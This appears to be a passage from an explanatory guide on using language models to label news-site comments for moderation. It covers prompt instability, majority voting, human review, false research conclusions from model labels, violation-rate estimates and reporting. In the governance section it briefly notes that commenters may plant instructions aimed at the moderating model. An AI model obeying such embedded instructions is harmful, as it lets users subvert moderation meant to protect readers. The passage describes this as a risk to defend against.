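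A low score is more informative, because it may mean that the news site's comments lack information the model needs or that its rule is vague. The developers tested GPT-3.5 on 12 labelling tasks, using a program that produced increasingly loose paraphrases. Repeated runs mostly scored above 0.8, but on some tasks the score fell quickly even when the paraphrases were still close to the original. One of these tasks was to guess how people had voted from profiles that left out their party and ideology. The test is also cheap, as the whole experiment cost around $158 for about three million labels. For most of the data sets, a 2 percent sample costing about $3 showed the same basic trends.

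The site shouldn't expect perfect stability, because people's labels change with wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators considered the tasks equivalent. Scores can also be unstable when the model's judgements are stable. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), people checked models' answers to the same questions under 12 prompt templates and found that correctness hardly varied. The site should therefore check how its program reads the replies before concluding that the model's judgements are unstable.

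### Voting across prompts and repeated runs

The simplest way to reduce the variation is to label each comment with several prompts and take the majority label. Liu tested this with 20 prompts that had the same meaning, asking two models to sort 500 questions by the type of answer expected, such as a person or a place. Accuracy ranged across the prompts from 55 to 81 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 39 to 76 percent for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

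For GPT-4o mini, average agreement was 0.71 between single prompts and 0.95 between majority votes of ten prompts. Average accuracy also rose by about 9 percent with majority voting. The 0.95 figure is somewhat inflated because groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts usually overlap. Most of the improvement in stability came with the first three to five prompts.

Voting over repeated runs of one prompt can also help. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority vote of three runs agreed with human judgements more often than the average single run. For two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the vote did better than the best of the three runs. Turning off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0 made the output consistent but lowered accuracy. A site that can run a prompt three times on each comment has a reason to vote instead of just turning off sampling, although this experiment didn't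 concern moderation.

Some evidence also comes from toxicity detection. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) combined prompts that asked models to judge comments from the perspective of particular groups, such as Black women. In most cases, a vote weighted towards the more accurate prompts beat each individual prompt. A small classifier trained to combine the prompts' answers did better still, but it needs labelled comments for training.

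Voting can't correct an error that most of the prompts share. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency" and illustrates it with PolitiFact, a collection of fact-checked statements, each given one of six labels from true to "pants on fire". Models chose the exact label only about 30 percent of the time, but their average distance from the right label was almost the same with every prompt. This is a better example of stable averages than of stable labels, because any two prompts gave the same statement the same label only 46 to 71 percent of the time. Still, the warning applies to moderation, where voting across ten paraphrases of "insult" won't correct a model that takes the word to mean only swearing.

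### Voting across models

Different models might make different mistakes, so a vote among them could correct more errors than a vote among paraphrases. The results are mixed. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the majority label of several models agreed better with individual people than the average single model did, by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha. Using the human coders' majority label instead raised agreement by 0.08. The paper warns that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, because a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

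*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) tested models on election-related social media posts, with categories such as hate speech, satire and conspiracy. Taking the majority vote of five models slightly lowered agreement with the crowd workers' majority labels. A vote counts weak and strong models equally, so adding models can make the result worse. The news site should compare any group of models with its best single model, not with the average one.

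Running several models also takes more computing power. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system for harmful German tweets in which nine trained models vote on every label. Running all nine at once takes 50 to 75 gigabytes of memory with compact models and 240 to 530 with the larger combinations.

### Sending disagreements to a person

The site can send split comments to a moderator instead of letting the majority decide. In the ten-comment example, these are comments 3 and 4. The moderator would decide both correctly, but so would a majority vote. Comment 5 would still get through, because the three wordings agree on it.

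Whether review is worth the extra work depends on where the errors come from. Suppose each of three wordings makes 30 errors on the site's 200 comments, and the moderator is always right:

| Source of the 30 errors | Errors after a vote | Comments sent to a person | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comment has the same 15% chance of an error, independent of wording | 12 | 77 | 1 |
| 20 comments are always wrong, and the others have occasional slips | 22 | 28 | 20 |
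| 20 comments are always wrong, and 20 borderline ones are a coin toss | 30 | 15 | 23 |

In the first case, voting works very well, but this case unrealistically assumes that the wordings fail independently. In the second, voting corrects nearly all the slips, so review adds little. In the third, voting achieves nothing, because the majority of three random votes is still random, but human review can settle most of the borderline comments. Neither method finds the 20 comments that every wording gets wrong, so moderators also have to check a random sample of comments on which the wordings agree.

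The human moderator won't always be right. In a Google experiment reported in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) compared labels from PaLM 2, an older model, with those of Google's human raters on four policies. The two disagreed on 7.4 percent of 80,000 decisions. The researchers reviewed 400 of these disagreements themselves, 100 for each policy. On hate speech, they sided with the model slightly more often than with the human rater (49 cases to 43). On the other three policies, they sided with the human more often, by the widest margin on violent extremism (50 to 34). They could not judge the remaining comments, between 5 and 16 per policy, without more context.

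The researchers weren't trained raters, so these figures are rough. The human raters had also seen the page around each comment, which the researchers and the model had not. The figures still suggest that a disagreement should go to a second moderator, not straight back to the one who gave the first label.

Thomas and colleagues also tried the model on real user reports, about 90 percent of which concerned acceptable content. On a sample of 2,700 items, they estimated that the model could remove 41.5 percent of the queue while passing on 95.1 percent of the violations. In a second trial, the model highlighted suspicious words for the raters. Their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in speed. The trial compared two weeks of highlighting with the two weeks before it, and the raters had volunteered, so something other than the highlighting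 may have contributed.

### Voting, another revision or a trained model

The news site could spend the same effort on another round of refinement, or use its labels to train a model. Here are rough costs, assuming half a minute per label and 10,000 comments a month, of which 3 percent split the vote:

| Option | Cost | Errors it is most likely to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Another round of refinement | A few hours of reading and editing, plus 2.5 hours to label 300 new test comments | Misreadings that affect many comments |
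| A vote of three wordings | Three times the model fees on every comment | Occasional slips |
| A vote, with a person deciding split comments | The same fees, plus 2.5 hours of moderators' time a month | Slips and borderline comments |
| Training a small classifier | More than 8 hours for 1,000 labels, and new labels after a rule change | Patterns that the labels show but the policy doesn't state |

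Refinement should come first if many errors share a cause, but a vote will probably help more if the errors change from run to run. Model fees are rarely an obstacle. At the prices Thomas and colleagues quoted in 2024, a human label cost around 100 times as much as a model label, so a vote of ten prompts cost about a tenth as much as one human label.

Thomas and colleagues estimate that a prompt with fixed examples needs tens of labels and a fine-tuned model needs thousands. An older model such as BERT may need fewer, since 1,000 labels were enough for it to beat GPT-4 on most tasks in Pangakis and Wolken's experiment. A trained classifier is cheap to run and gives the same comment the same label every time, so it suits a rule that seldom changes.

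The site can also use its labels without training a model, by adding the labelled comments most similar to each new comment to the prompt. This requires hundreds of labels. With the larger PaLM 2 model, it raised accuracy on harassment from 86.2 percent with fixed examples to 90.1 percent, and on hate speech from 90.3 to 91.1 percent. But the method depends on correct labels. When the researchers reversed the label of one of the five examples, accuracy on hate speech fell to 88.9 percent, below the result with fixed examples.

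### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Errors that seem tolerable in individual labels can still distort statistics based on those labels. If the news site reports that sports readers are ruder than politics readers, the difference may come from its prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. The title refers to "p-hacking", trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

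They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science, including three on hate speech, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a model's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

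GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26 percent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's missed it in 32 percent of cases and reversed it in 4 percent. The overall risk weights cases with and without a real difference equally:

risk = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2 = (0.263 + 0.317 + 0.043) / 2 = 0.31

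The risk ranged from 31 percent for the best models to 50 percent for the smallest, close to the 53 percent for random labels. On the three hate speech tasks, GPT-4o's risk was 26, 34 and 39 percent. Models with high accuracy could also lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some configurations with an F1 of 0.93 had a risk of 50 percent. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) likewise found that models with similar accuracy can lead to different scientific conclusions.

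Calling these conclusions "wrong" is somewhat strong, because a few labels can move a result from just under the significance threshold to just over it. The error rate was close to 70 percent for results near the threshold. Baumann and colleagues found that in 34 to 42 percent of the wrong conclusions, the estimate from the model's labels was not significantly different from the one based on human labels; the remaining cases were clearer failures. The models they tested are no longer current, though the gains from larger models were already shrinking within this group.

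### Why prompts matter little on average but can decide a result

Baumann and colleagues also measured how easily someone could get a false result on purpose. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one in 94.4 percent of cases. When there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed it in about 68 percent. With only the seven best models, the figures were 69.7, 68.1 and 19.9 percent. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to "a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the figures come from choosing among models as well as prompts, so they don't show what paraphrases could do with a single model.

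The same study found that prompt choices accounted for only about 0.1 percent of the explained variance in the risk of a wrong conclusion. This is consistent with the first finding, which concerns the worst case rather than the average. Suppose five prompts are used to test five hypotheses, and each prompt gives a false result on a different one. Every prompt is wrong 20 percent of the time, so knowing which prompt a researcher used doesn't help predict an error. But a researcher who chooses the prompt for each hypothesis after seeing the results can get a false result on all five.

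The 0.1 percent is also a narrow finding. The statistical model explained only 15.4 percent of the variance. It recorded whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed, but not its exact wording. It also included F1 as a separate factor, so any benefit a good prompt has through better labels is counted under F1. Elsewhere in the study, F1 differed by more than 10 percentage points on average between the best and worst prompts for a task. Refinement may therefore still be useful, but the result means that following general advice, such as adding examples, won't protect a researcher from false conclusions.

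### Reporting a violation rate

A platform that publishes the share of comments its model flags has the same problem. Suppose 2 percent of the news site's comments are insults. The first prompt finds 75 percent of insults and wrongly flags 12.5 percent of other comments, so it flags

0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.125 = 13.8 percent

The revised prompt catches 82 percent of violating comments and wrongly flags 9.2 percent of acceptable ones, so it flags 10.7 percent of all comments. If the site switched prompts in June and published the flag rates from before and after, its readers would seem to have become more polite even if their behaviour hadn't changed. To compare two periods, the site has to run the same configuration on comments from both.

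It can also correct for known errors:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With the first prompt's figures, this gives (0.1375 − 0.125) / (0.75 − 0.125) = 2 percent, which is correct. But if the true false positive rate were 13 percent instead of 12.5, the correct estimate for the same flagged share would be 1.2 percent. For rare violations, having moderators label a random sample is safer. If 20 of 1,000 sampled comments are insults, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way.

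Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about research. With 100 human labels alone, false differences appeared in about 10 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 38 percent with uncorrected model labels. More advanced corrections also reduced false differences, but they could raise the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Small human samples also miss many real differences, so researchers have to decide which error would do more harm.

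To stop researchers from choosing a configuration because of the result it gives, Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, models and prompts before the analysis. This works less well with LLMs than with experiments on people, because a researcher can easily try hundreds of prompts in private and then register the best one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes committing to an analysis with a model that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can have tried it beforehand. But researchers then have to wait for the model, and a prompt written for an older one may not suit it.

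### What to ask of a claimed improvement

Many papers leave out information that readers need to judge their results. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 85 papers that recommended LLMs for labelling and found that 48 didn't address validation. *OLAF* (2025), which covers labelling in software engineering research, notes that papers sometimes omit the prompt, the model version or the decoding settings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues that a model should meet the same standards as a trained human coder.

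If the news site announces that its new prompt agrees better with its moderators, a reader should ask these questions:

| Question | The news site's answer might be | Without it, a reader can't tell whether |
|---|---|---|
| How many prompts did you try? | 25, including abandoned ones | The best score was mostly luck |
| Which comments did you use for what? | 200 to revise, 500 to select, 300 to test once | The prompt only fits comments its author had read |
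| How well do moderators agree? | Kappa of 0.85 on the same 300 comments | A kappa of 0.68 is poor or close to the human ceiling |
| How did both kinds of error change? | Wrongful flags fell from 12.5% to 9.2%, missed insults from 25% to 18% | The model only became stricter or more lenient |
| Which model version and settings did you use? | The full dated name, output format, cut-off and temperature | Anyone else could get the same result |
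| When were the comments written and tested? | Comments from March to May, tested in June | The result still applies |

The site should also publish the original prompt's results on the same test and the new prompt's stability score. If possible, it should release the comments with both sets of labels. Readers could then check for problems the site didn't think of, such as extra wrongful flags on comments in dialect.

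### Whether a prompt can govern a community

Even a prompt that passes all these checks only produces labels. A community also has to decide who writes its rules, how members can challenge a decision, and when a moderator may make an exception. If a cyclist and a driver insult each other under the bus-lane article, a moderator might remove both comments, warn one reader or close the thread, and the choice may depend on what happened between the two readers last week. A better definition of "insult" doesn't settle any of this. Neumann and colleagues also warned that a prompt can't guarantee how the model behaves.

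Readers can also try to get around a prompt. Thomas and colleagues warn that a comment may contain instructions aimed at the model, or bury an insult in harmless text. Their model was less accurate on longer comments even when nobody was trying to fool it. They also recommend against sending appeals back to the same model, which would probably repeat its mistake. Someone therefore has to be available to hear appeals, however accurate the prompt is.

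The main reply is that the alternative is often a trained classifier, which is harder to question. A reader can object to a sentence in a prompt, but can't find the rule behind a removal in a classifier's millions of numbers. Thomas and colleagues point out that policy experts can respond faster to new threats because they can edit a prompt themselves, without waiting for engineers.

This is an advantage only if the site publishes the prompt, and a published prompt is easier to evade. People also can't tell from the prompt alone how the model applies it. Liu's 20 prompts all asked for the same thing, but their accuracy differed by more than 25 percentage points. A community that wants to hold its moderators to account therefore needs the test results as well as the prompt, and a person with the authority to overrule the model.
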